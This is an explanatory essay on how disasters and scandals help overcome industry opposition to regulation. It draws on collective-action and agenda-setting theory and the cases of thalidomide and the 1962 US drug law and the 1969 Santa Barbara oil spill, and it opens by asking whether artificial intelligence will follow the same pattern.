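# How disasters and scandals overcome industry opposition to regulation, and whether artificial intelligence will follow the pattern

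## Why industries usually win, and what a sudden event can change

Companies usually oppose new regulations that would cost them money, and they often block them, even when a rule would benefit the public more than it would cost the companies. Occasionally a disaster or scandal leads a legislature to pass, within months, a proposal that had stalled for years. The US passed its 1962 drug law after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez. Artificial intelligence (AI) may follow the same pattern, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems, while the people those systems might harm number in the billions.

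Economists and political scientists have studied both why industries usually win and what a sudden event can change. Their explanation of why industries usually win is older and simpler, and it starts from arithmetic.

### Ten firms against a hundred million people

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten firms 20 million dollars and would be worth 5 dollars to each of 100 million people. The firms would lose 200 million dollars and the public would gain 500 million, so a legislature that simply compared the totals would pass the rule.

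Suppose a 4-million-dollar lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing from 80 per cent to 50. Each firm would lose 20 million dollars if the rule passed, so the 30-point drop is worth 6 million dollars to each. One firm could pay for the whole campaign and still come out 2 million dollars ahead. If all ten share the bill, each pays 400,000 dollars.

The public could match that campaign for 4 cents a head, but nobody has a reason to send in the 4 cents, because one person's share doesn't change the result and that person gets the 5 dollars anyway if the others win. If only 100,000 public-spirited people contribute, each has to give 40 dollars to protect a benefit of 5 dollars. Most people will never hear of the rule, since reading about it isn't worth an evening of their time.

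The American economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where he argued against the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to advance it. Unless a group is quite small, he wrote, or something forces or separately rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", even when they all agree about the goal and how to reach it. In the example, the ten firms are a concentrated interest, a small group in which each member stands to gain or lose a great deal. The 100 million people are a diffuse public, in which each member has too little at stake to organise.

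Small groups have a milder form of the same problem. Each of the ten firms would prefer that the other nine pay, and Olson thought small groups usually do less than would serve them best. Even so, the firms will make some effort, which the public probably won't.

The counts Olson collected, most of them from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, fit the argument. In a congressional index of lobbying organisations from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The National Consumers' League had enrolled about one American consumer in 160,000. These figures are old, and they measure presence in Washington rather than influence over policy.

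Some large groups do lobby, and Olson argued that they form for another purpose and lobby on the side. American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly because it helped defend them in malpractice suits and sent them a journal they needed, and its political power was a by-product. People who breathe the same air have no such organisation to start from. In environmental law, according to an article by the political scientist Melnick, cleaner air benefits each citizen by a small amount, while the costs tend to fall heavily on a relatively small number of companies.

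Olson thought an industry's outsized power was limited to questions that mainly concern itself, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. Business as a whole, he thought, has the usual troubles of large groups, and it had failed to stop the growth of social-welfare legislation and progressive taxation. A single industry is also "less formidable" once a question divides the whole country, because it then has to face organised labour and other large organisations. An industry therefore has good reason to keep a question about itself from becoming a national one.

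### Who pays and who benefits

Olson's argument can't be the whole story, because laws like the one in the example do exist. The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to work out when such laws pass. He edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of individual agencies, partly because he found the prevailing theory, that regulated industries "capture" their regulators, much too simple. His closing chapter, as summarised in DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), sorts policies by whether the costs and the benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples below come from a Stanford Graduate School of Business lecture, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

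| Type of politics | Who pays | Who benefits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Increases in welfare |
| Interest group | A small group | Another small group | Telecommunications |
| Client | Nearly everyone | A small group | Work on rivers and harbours |
| Entrepreneurial | A small group | Nearly everyone | Closing loopholes |

Safety regulation mostly belongs in the bottom row. A few manufacturers pay for the tests, the double hulls or the seat belts, and everyone who might have had an accident benefits. Wilson called this type entrepreneurial because it depends on somebody, perhaps a senator or a campaigner, taking up the cause of people who have not organised themselves.

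With safety rules, a figure like the 5 dollars in the example is nearly always an average. Suppose a rule prevents 50 deaths, and economists value preventing each one at 10 million dollars. The total benefit is 500 million dollars, or 5 dollars for each of 100 million people. But almost all of the benefit goes to 50 people, and before an accident nobody can say who they are. If those 50 knew, they would be a concentrated interest with far more at stake than the firms. An accident reveals whom an earlier rule would have saved. Their families can find one another, hire lawyers and testify, and the politics begins to resemble a contest between two small groups.

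The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, raised a harder problem for the scheme, which is that often no one knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This may be normal for a new technology. Companies can still estimate what a testing requirement would cost them next year, but estimates of the harm it would prevent are usually much vaguer.

### Problems, proposals and politics

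Wilson's scheme identifies which laws need a champion, but not when the champion succeeds. The most widely used account of timing comes from John Kingdon, who studied how the US federal government made health and transport policy in the 1970s and early 1980s. Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984, updated edition 2013) describes three largely independent "streams" of activity.

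- The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them through statistics, through reports on how existing programmes are doing, and through crises.
- The policy stream holds proposals. Specialists draft them, argue over them and revise them, often for years and often with no prospect of action.
- The politics stream consists of which party holds office, what organised interests want, and what elected officials take the national mood to be.

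A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. An accident or an election can open one. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that even a newly appointed judge or a quarrel between parties can change the political conditions.

Someone usually has to prepare a solution before officials turn to the problem, because attention tends to shift to another problem before anyone has had time to design a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Kingdon calls such a person a policy entrepreneur, someone who keeps a proposal ready and puts time and reputation into attaching it to a problem when the chance comes. Some entrepreneurs are visible, such as advocates and lobbyists. Brookings also counts "hidden" ones, the analysts and academics who work on a scheme long before anyone asks for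 it.

Windows close for several reasons. The economist Anthony Downs observed in 1972 that the public may lose interest once it sees what fixing the problem would cost. Another crisis may push the first aside. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the matter, sometimes after doing very little. Or nobody may have a workable proposal, and the window closes without new regulation. An industry that cannot prevent a window from opening can still try to wait until it closes. In the worked example, firms lose little by waiting, because each will still have 20 million dollars at stake next year, while the public's interest will probably have faded.

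None of this lets anyone predict whether a law will pass. The three streams are easy to identify after a bill has passed but much harder to measure beforehand. Kingdon's scheme is most useful as a checklist: whether a drafted proposal existed before the event, who was promoting it, and which politicians had reason to want it.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full, has five parts.

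The event is sudden, and rare enough that people do not see it as ordinary misfortune. It can reasonably be called harmful, or it reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

Much of a sudden event's effect comes from everyone learning about it at once. In ordinary times a company knows about a defect first, the regulator second and the public last, if at all. By the time reporters start asking, the company has prepared an explanation and officials have heard it. When a tanker runs aground, everyone sees the oil on the same day, and the company has to improvise like everyone else.

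COVID-19 had killed more than 2 million people, and commentators had been calling it a focusing event for a year, when DeLeo and colleagues asked whether it was one. They concluded that it did not fit Birkland's definition, because experts had expected a pandemic, this one spread over weeks and months, and it struck everywhere. It still took over the agendas of Congress and the press, so an event can dominate politics without meeting the definition. But DeLeo and colleagues doubted that it would produce the kind of lessons and laws that follow a sudden disaster in one place.

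Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. He argued more broadly that such events favour the weaker side. Dominant groups hold their position partly by keeping certain issues off the agenda, and a disaster can put an issue there without their consent. Groups that had raised the issue for years to little effect suddenly have an audience.

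The evidence firmly supports part of this. Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated a policy field. They could also mobilise interest groups, which often fought afterwards over whether to widen the issue or contain it. The course of that fight varied considerably with the type of event and how the groups in the field had organised. A disaster gives the weaker side an opening, and the stronger side tries to close it. One method is to argue that no one could have foreseen the event. DeLeo and colleagues note that such claims shift blame from human failing to chance, which leaves less to regulate.

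### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper connects Birkland's work on attention with Olson's on who organises. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on corporate control, above all on hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The four countries ended up with very different rules, but in each, according to Culpepper, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against substantial political opposition.

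Culpepper attributes this to the low salience of the subject. Salience is how much attention an issue gets from the public and the press, and he measures it by how important the issue is to the average voter relative to other issues. Few voters care about takeover law. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, quotes him on the two advantages managers have on such questions: "a strong lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators and reporters toward managerial expertise". He gives campaign donations much less weight. Officials need people who understand the subject, and those people work for the companies, so they end up on the committee that drafts the rules.

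In the Netherlands, for example, the Peters Committee of 1997 was asked to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and the stock exchange, the pension funds and the association of companies that issue securities all had seats, but the unions had none. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper argues that it did what managers most wanted, because their takeover defences survived.

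These advantages shrink when the public starts to pay attention. In "Business Power and Democratic Politics", the last chapter of his book, Culpepper (2010) finds that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Journalists then have a reason to learn the technical details, politicians see that they can win votes on the issue, and the industry's expertise, which used to settle the argument, becomes one opinion among several. The collapse of the energy company Enron drew this kind of attention to accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which few voters had thought about before.

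A jump in salience matters only if people already hold views that it can bring out. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), an interview about their book *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee draw on an idea from the political scientist V. O. Key. Key separated the opinions that polls regularly record, the opinions of activists and organised groups, and latent opinion, which people hold but do not act on until an event brings it to mind. Governments can plan around polls and activists, but latent opinion worries them because they cannot tell how much of it there is. Lee claims that a scandal helps with Olson's problem by making people angry and by reducing a complicated issue to a simple one that everyone knows everyone else has heard about. In the worked example, the 100 million people still have only 5 dollars each at stake, but they no longer need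 to spend an evening finding out about the rule, and a legislator can guess how they will feel about a vote against it.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, qualifies his own argument in two ways. First, business can win a noisy contest, as it did in a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax. Its associations united against the tax and called it a killer of small and medium-sized firms, and the press took up the phrase. High salience therefore weakens an industry but does not remove its influence, and an industry that can speak for sympathetic people, such as small shopkeepers or patients, may do well in public. Second, salience helps the public only when people are getting the same news. Where the audiences of different outlets follow entirely different stories, a scandal that fills one half of the press may get little coverage in the other.

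### Events that change the agenda and leave the law alone

There is much better evidence that disasters put issues on the agenda than that they lead to laws. Cairney and Zahariadis write that many windows for major change open but most close before anyone uses them. School shootings in the United States are the standard example. They are sudden and terrible, and the whole country learns of them at once, but they do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to intense conflict. When both sides are already organised, each floods the debate with its own account of the problem, and the extra attention cancels out. Birkland found something similar after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Its effects were hard to see, nuclear politics had already polarised, and it produced less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, which ended a fourteen-year deadlock in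 Congress.

DeLeo and colleagues review research that gives further reason for caution. Single events tend not to open windows for policy change. Windows open more often after several similar events, sometimes including events in neighbouring places. A law passed after a disaster may also change little, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

Concentrated interests have an obvious reason to do better at the later stages. A hearing causes an industry some embarrassment, while a binding rule costs the ten firms 200 million dollars. The rule is also decided after the hearing, when fewer people are watching. The detailed regulations that put a law into effect come later still, when the issue has returned to quiet politics and the same experts are involved.

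The theory also looks stronger than it is because of which cases people remember. People who look into the origins of a famous safety law usually find a disaster, but they seldom look for disasters that no law followed. A fair test needs both kinds of case, and it needs to follow the successful laws long enough to show whether the industry won back what it had lost. It should also examine how much an event changed the outcome and how much it only sped up a bill that would have passed anyway.

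## Thalidomide and the US drug law of 1962

The 1962 drug law is a good first case because a bill already existed when the scandal broke, so one can compare what its sponsor proposed with what Congress passed.

The 1962 law replaced parts of an earlier law that had also followed a disaster. John Swann, historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, describes that disaster in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, in a chemical relative of antifreeze. It tested the mixture for taste and colour, and no law required it to test anything else. Patients began to die within days. Bills that had stalled in Congress then advanced, and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new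 drug was safe before they sold it, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not act within 60 days, the drug could go on sale.

### A bill about prices

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the price of medicines in 1959 as chairman of the Senate's subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly. One example was prednisolone, which patients took for arthritis. A tablet cost 1.6 cents to make and 29.8 cents to buy, so a patient who took it steadily paid about $30 a month.

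The hearings then produced testimony the senators had not been looking for, that companies were selling drugs that did not work. A former medical director of a drug company told them that companies "market so many of their failures", according to the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He said that with luck, timing and promotion, a bag of asafetida (a pungent plant resin) could pass for a wonder drug, and that by the time doctors found out, the company would have two new products ready. Kefauver had begun by investigating overcharging, and selling a drug that did nothing was an extreme form of it.

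Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that would have changed patent law to lower drug prices and given the FDA more control over how companies tested drugs. The industry opposed it stridently, as did the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of Kefauver's own party. The White House did not support it at first. Congress seemed ready to block reform or allow only mild measures, according to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry. Kefauver was an entrepreneur in Wilson's sense, but he had achieved little after more than two years of hearings.

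### The application on Frances Kelsey's desk

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati asked the FDA to approve Kevadon, its brand of thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had developed the drug as a sedative, and patients in more than 40 countries were taking it. It seemed almost impossible to overdose on, and it relieved morning sickness.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. Kriplen's *The Heroine of the FDA* describes what the three reviewers found. The chemist noticed mistakes in the translations from German. The pharmacologist doubted the value of the animal tests because animals absorbed the drug poorly. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports read like advertising testimonials, and she recognised a few of the names from weak papers she had checked at the American Medical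 Association's journal. She sent the application back as incomplete before the 60 days ran out.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked thalidomide to peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition. Merrell had not mentioned the link. Kelsey had learned from her wartime work on malaria drugs that a drug could affect a mother and a fetus differently, so she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell telephoned, complained to her superiors, threatened to go to the commissioner and called her complaints "slightly libelous", but her superiors backed her.

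At this stage Kelsey was holding up the drug because the evidence was poor. Neither she nor anyone else at the FDA knew about the birth defects. In November 1961 the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz reported that thalidomide was probably causing severe malformations, mainly missing or stunted limbs, and an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, independently reached the same conclusion. Grünenthal took the drug off the German market. Merrell passed the news to Kelsey on 30 November but did not withdraw its application until March 1962.

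Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, according to Tantibanchachai in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The drug also reached patients in the United States, where Merrell gave it away in what it called clinical testing. The company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Tantibanchachai counts at least 207 pregnant women among them, while the FDA historian Swann gives a figure of over 600. The usual count of American births with thalidomide defects is 17. Swann attributes about ten to Merrell's supposed trial and about seven to pills families had brought from abroad.

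### How a stale story became a sensation

American newspapers and magazines had already reported most of this. *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, a Scientific American podcast transcript, traces the earlier coverage. *Time* ran "Sleeping Pill Nightmare" in February 1962, which gave the drug's American brand name, and returned to the subject in March. On 12 April the *New York Times* carried an article on page 37 about the findings of Helen Taussig, a Johns Hopkins heart specialist who had gone to Europe to investigate. Few people seem to have noticed these reports. Merrell had written to warn only the 37 doctors it had listed in its application.

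Taussig also told Congress. Kefauver's staff saw that the story could help a bill that was losing momentum, so they leaked it to the *Washington Post*, including Kelsey's part in it. The editors thought their science reporter's writing was too dull and gave the story to Morton Mintz, a general reporter. His article ran on the front page on 15 July 1962 with Kelsey's photograph, under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market".

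Newspapers across the country picked up the story. The next day Sherri Chessen, who presented a children's television programme in Arizona and was pregnant with her fifth child, read about thalidomide in her local paper. Her husband had brought a sedative back from London, and her doctor found that it was thalidomide. She told the *Arizona Republic*, hoping to warn other women. The hospital then cancelled her abortion, and reporters followed her to Sweden, where she had the abortion.

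On 1 August President Kennedy told a press conference that the case showed the need to protect consumers from "harmful or worthless drug products". About a week later he gave Kelsey a medal at the White House. The Senate passed a drug bill unanimously two weeks after that. The House approved the final text on 4 October by 347 votes to none, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after Mintz's article.

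The scandal does not quite fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which requires policymakers and the public to learn of the event at almost the same time. The company, the FDA and the staff of Kefauver's Senate subcommittee had all known for months before the public did. Most Americans learned of it together because the subcommittee's staff chose when to publicize it. Reports in February and April had described the same disaster, but they had no heroine and were not on the front page, and Congress did nothing.

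### What the law gained and what Kefauver lost

Time's *Medicine* (1962), an article on the new law, and Clarke, in *50 Years*, an FDA anniversary account, list most of the changes.

| | Under the 1938 law | Under the 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| What a manufacturer must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works for the use claimed |
| If the FDA takes no action | The drug can go on sale after 60 days | The drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it |
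| Testing on patients | Light regulation | The manufacturer first submits animal results and a plan, the FDA can stop the test, and patients must consent |
| Prescription drug advertising | The Federal Trade Commission oversees it | The FDA oversees it, and advertisements must state side effects |
| Removing a dangerous drug | A long legal procedure | The FDA can order withdrawal at once |

Some of these ideas predated the scandal. Proof of effectiveness came out of the price hearings, and the 1961 bill already included tighter control of testing, which was one reason medical researchers had turned against it. According to an FDA history, Kefauver reintroduced the bill after the public outcry with provisions the agency had drafted specifically to prevent another thalidomide.

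Kefauver had mainly wanted to lower drug prices by creating more competition, but the final law largely abandoned that aim. His most controversial proposal was a change to drug patents. According to the introduction to an FDA oral history, Congress deleted most of the pricing clauses before passing the bill. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill*, a newspaper report of the Senate vote, stated under the headline "Victory for Kefauver" that he had lost the provision meant to lower prices. Time expected the law to raise the price of some drugs by a few cents.

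The industry failed to stop the testing rules but defeated the patent clause. Patents protected the profits of every leading firm, whereas the testing rules, according to *Time*, would make little difference to companies whose standards were already high and would mostly hurt their weaker competitors. Thalidomide gave voters strong views about untested pills but not about patent terms. In the summer of 1962, a senator would have had to answer for voting against testing, but not for quietly dropping the patent clause. Culpepper's point about salience seems to apply to individual clauses within a bill.

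### A safety failure and a rule about effectiveness

The most important new rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked, but the thalidomide scandal was about safety. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and a company could have proved that without much difficulty. The old safety requirement had already kept it off the American market, as Peltzman points out.

Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have protected the 17 American children either. The new controls on testing might have protected the ten or so whose mothers got the drug from Merrell's doctors, since the FDA would have known who was handing out the tablets and could have stopped them. No rule in the table would have protected the others, because their families had obtained the drug abroad.

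The mismatch may have been smaller than it looks. The old system had kept thalidomide out only because a reviewer objected in time and kept objecting for more than a year, and Taussig was convinced that American rules could have let the drug through. The 1962 law dealt with this weakness directly by ending automatic approval. Safety and effectiveness also overlap. Even before 1962, the FDA had decided in some cases that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective. This makes sense for serious illness, where a useless drug exposes patients to risk without benefit and takes the place of a useful treatment.

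The effectiveness clause passed mainly because it was ready when one of Kingdon's policy windows opened. Kennedy's phrase "harmful or worthless" linked safety and effectiveness, and by October few legislators had any reason to separate them.

### The FDA's own part

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the FDA a much more central role in this story. His history *Reputation and Power* (2010), as summarised by a former FDA reviewer in the magazine Asterisk, rejects the idea that catastrophe is the "mother" of American drug policy. The FDA had helped to draft the reform bill that was foundering in Congress, and Mintz confirmed the details of his article with the agency. Carpenter describes Kelsey's triumph as "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation".

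He finds something similar in 1937 and 1938. The FDA had wanted more authority for some time before the sulfanilamide poisonings, which killed more than 100 people. Newspapers gave the poisonings limited coverage, and most of the victims were African-American men. The public became sympathetic after a report, written with help from the Department of Agriculture, drew attention to the death of a young white girl.

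Carpenter's evidence explains the timing of the 1962 law and much of its content. It is weaker evidence that the law would have passed without the disaster, because the same agency and the same senator had been pushing the same bill without success until July. Peltzman, who thought the law a mistake, doubted that Congress would have passed it without thalidomide, and the FDA oral history, which takes the side of the law's supporters, reaches the same judgement. A weaker bill might still have passed in a year or two.

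The episode also improved the FDA's public reputation. Carpenter told Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that Kelsey's refusal was "the most vivid event" in building it. Other officials shared her tenacity, according to a review of his book on the legal site Jotwell, but they had not been on the front page. That reputation mattered in the quieter years when officials had to interpret the new law. Industries often win concessions at this stage, but the FDA entered it with more public trust than it had ever had. The statute required substantial evidence that a drug worked. The FDA came to interpret this as randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a comparison treatment, and it divided testing in people into formal phases.

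### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Peltzman asked whether buyers of medicines had gained from the 1962 law. He counted "new chemical entities", meaning drugs with a chemical formula that no company had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Introductions might have fallen anyway, so he estimated how many drugs companies would have launched under the old law. His equation was

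n = a + bX + cP − kN

where n is the number of new drugs in a year, X measures the number of prescriptions sold about two years earlier, P measures spending on doctors at that time, and N is the number of new drugs that companies had already introduced since 1945. A larger market encourages companies to develop more drugs, and a market that already has plenty discourages them. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962, where it accounted for 80 per cent of the variation, and then put in the market figures for later years. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and he attributed the whole gap to the law.

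Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they would have stopped prescribing the bad drugs after trying them, and sales would have dropped. He found almost no drop. New drugs from 1960 to 1962 made up an average of 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories one year after launch, and the same share after four years.

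Peltzman then measured the loss in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. By his estimates, one year's new drugs gave buyers $51.9 million of surplus annually before the law and $9.9 million after it. This $42 million loss recurs every year that the missing drugs would have been in use. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a permanent loss of $42 million a year is worth $420 million today. After allowing for wasted spending and for drugs that go out of use, he put the loss at $300–400 million for each year the law was in force. Slightly higher prices, which he blamed on weaker competition, cost another $50 million. Altogether, he compared the law to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion that Americans spent each year on prescription drugs.

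He also checked whether experts thought the newer drugs were better, using hospital purchases, the lists of drugs that Illinois and California would pay for, and the American Medical Association's published evaluations. The first two gave the law no support. The evaluations were less clear. By Peltzman's deliberately harsh reading, the association had doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs it assessed from 1960–62 (20 per cent) and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70 (just under 10 per cent). He set this fall aside, partly because it was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, but his conclusion that quality did not improve is firmer than these figures justify. They don't answer his main complaint, though, because the number of drugs that the association considered effective also fell, from about 21 a year to 12.

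The article's figures leave out safety, so they include no benefit for the chance of preventing another thalidomide. Peltzman examined unusually harmful drugs in a separate study, which he said made the law's overall balance of benefits and harms worse.

### The replies

Milton Friedman soon presented the findings in a 1973 *Newsweek* column, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman. Critics mainly objected to Peltzman attributing the entire gap to the law.

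Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other things that could have reduced the number of new drugs. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Better science had made safety testing more expensive, and companies might have done much of it without a law, if only to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened companies, doctors and patients. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that new drugs would have become scarcer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". Peltzman's equation includes none of these causes, so his estimate of the law's effect also includes whatever they contributed.

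The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years and that only marginal ones had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this. Most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did at least one of the FDA's own. New drugs' share of drug sales fell from 20 per cent for those introduced in 1957–61 to 5.5 per cent for those introduced in 1967–71.

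Grabowski and colleagues proposed Britain as a comparison because its drug companies resembled American ones but worked under very different rules. Peltzman had made a rough version of the same comparison. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. Worldwide causes should have affected both countries, and fear of new drugs ought to have been at least as strong in Britain, where thalidomide had been sold. A fall of more than half relative to Britain suggests that a cause specific to the United States was responsible for much of the decline. The 1962 law is the obvious candidate, though perhaps not for all of it.

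A more basic problem is that Peltzman's sales test works only if doctors can tell from experience whether a drug is helping. Many patients get better without treatment or feel better because they expect to, which is why researchers run controlled trials. If doctors couldn't tell, steady sales show only that they went on prescribing. Peltzman's partial answer was that the 16 older drugs the medical association doubted lost about 13 per cent of their market share each year, so doctors were learning something. But his method counts the FDA's evidence only as a way to avoid wasted purchases. The reviewer in Asterisk argues that the agency's demand for trials spread better research methods across the industry, a benefit that would not show up in sales figures from the 1960s.

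Economists continued the argument in *Peltzman Revisited* (2022), which finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. It also finds that people waiting for an approved drug often turn to treatments outside the FDA's control that may be unsafe or useless, a harm of delay that earlier calculations missed.

In the 1970s these studies had little effect on the law. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes their "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers. Peltzman was puzzled that the law faced no serious threat of repeal, since he thought it harmed consumers without clearly benefiting producers. One explanation is that patients who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed cannot identify themselves. They are therefore even less able to organise than the diffuse public Kefauver spoke for, whose difficulty in organising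 had protected the industry before 1962.

In the 1980s, cancer and AIDS patients demanded drugs that were still in testing. Carpenter thinks their moral criticism changed the FDA far more than economists' complaints about delay. The agency responded by letting patients with no alternative take experimental drugs, and it began to approve some medicines on fewer trials or on earlier signs of benefit. From 1992 companies paid fees to fund faster reviews, which led critics to suspect that the agency had grown too close to the industry. The reviewer in *Asterisk*, who worked at the FDA from 2008, reports that the lag behind Europe has since disappeared.

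## Three oil spills: Santa Barbara 1969, Exxon Valdez 1989 and Deepwater Horizon 2010

The thalidomide case alone cannot show whether the waiting bill, the press coverage or the President's support mattered most. Oil spills allow a better comparison because one industry had three disasters that drew national attention, and Congress reacted differently to each.

| | Santa Barbara | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon |
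|---|---|---|---|
| Date of accident | 28 January 1969 | 24 March 1989 | 20 April 2010 |
| Source of the oil | Offshore well | Tanker | Offshore well |
| US gallons spilled | 3 to 4 million | About 11 million | About 210 million |
| Deaths in the accident | None | None | 11 |
| Main law that followed | National Environmental Policy Act | Oil Pollution Act | No comprehensive law |
| Votes | Senate unanimous, House 372–15 | Senate 99–0, House 360–0 | House 209–193, no Senate vote |
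| Accident to signature | 11 months | 17 months | |

The worst accident led to the least legislation, so neither the volume of oil nor the number of deaths can explain the results.

### A blowout in view of the city

Santa Barbara, a coastal city in California with about 75,000 people, lived largely on tourism and its university. Its officials had opposed drilling for years. *Blowout in Santa Barbara Channel* (Doumani and Price, 1970), a chronology for the Library of Congress, records that the county asked the Interior Department in 1967 to postpone leasing the federal seabed for a year. It later asked for six months and got 60 days. In February 1968 the department sold leases on 71 tracts for $603 million. Stewart Udall, the Interior Secretary who approved the sale, had told the city it had "nothing to fear". According to Pacific Standard's oral history *‘The Ocean Is Boiling’*, he apologised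 in 1970 and explained that the government had needed the money for the war in Vietnam. The regulator therefore had its own financial reason to allow drilling.

Union Oil ran Platform A, about six miles offshore, for itself and several partners. Offshore wells are lined with casing, steel pipe cemented into the hole to keep oil and gas from escaping into the surrounding rock. Federal rules called for the outermost pipe to reach at least 300 feet below the sea floor and the next one at least 861. In Union's well, the two pipes reached 15 and 238 feet, under a plan the US Geological Survey had approved.

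On 28 January 1969 the well, then 3,479 feet deep, blew out as the crew was pulling out the drill pipe. They regained control at the wellhead in 13 minutes, but this trapped the pressure below. Oil and gas forced their way through the uncased rock and erupted from the sea floor, in places more than 1,000 feet from the platform. Union plugged the well with mud and cement after about eleven days, but other leaks opened within days, and oil was still seeping out a year later.

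Estimates of the flow from the Santa Barbara spill ranged from 500 to 5,000 barrels a day, and Alan Allen, a scientist at a local research company, called 5,000 conservative. A history written in 1969, which femalefaust (2010) reposted on a blog as *The People of Santa Barbara*, criticizes the Interior Department for neither raising its much lower estimate nor explaining how it had arrived at it. Scientific American's *Gulf Spillover* (2010) gives a total of 80,000 to 100,000 barrels, about a tenth of what the tanker Torrey Canyon had spilled off south-west England two years earlier.

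The Santa Barbara spill was easy to see and photograph. The wind kept the oil offshore for a week, then turned, and on 4 February crude covered the harbour and beaches within two hours. Newspapers around the world printed pictures of dying seabirds. NOAA, the federal ocean agency, attributes the public outcry that followed to the nationwide coverage. Union Oil's president, Fred Hartley, is remembered for saying he was "amazed at the publicity for the loss of a few birds". Doumani and Price thought the newspapers had exaggerated many of their reports.

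Two days after the blowout, residents founded Get Oil Out, or GOO. One of its founders says its petition drew more than 200,000 signatures. Members posted flasks of oil to legislators and sent boats, and a helicopter trailing a fishing line, to occupy the spot where a company planned to put a new platform. They differed from a typical diffuse public because the oil had fouled their own beaches and some of them, one organiser recalled, could telephone their congressman.

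### Did the spill cause the National Environmental Policy Act?

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970, 338 days after the blowout. The act created a Council on Environmental Quality to advise the President and required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before any major action, such as a sale of drilling leases.

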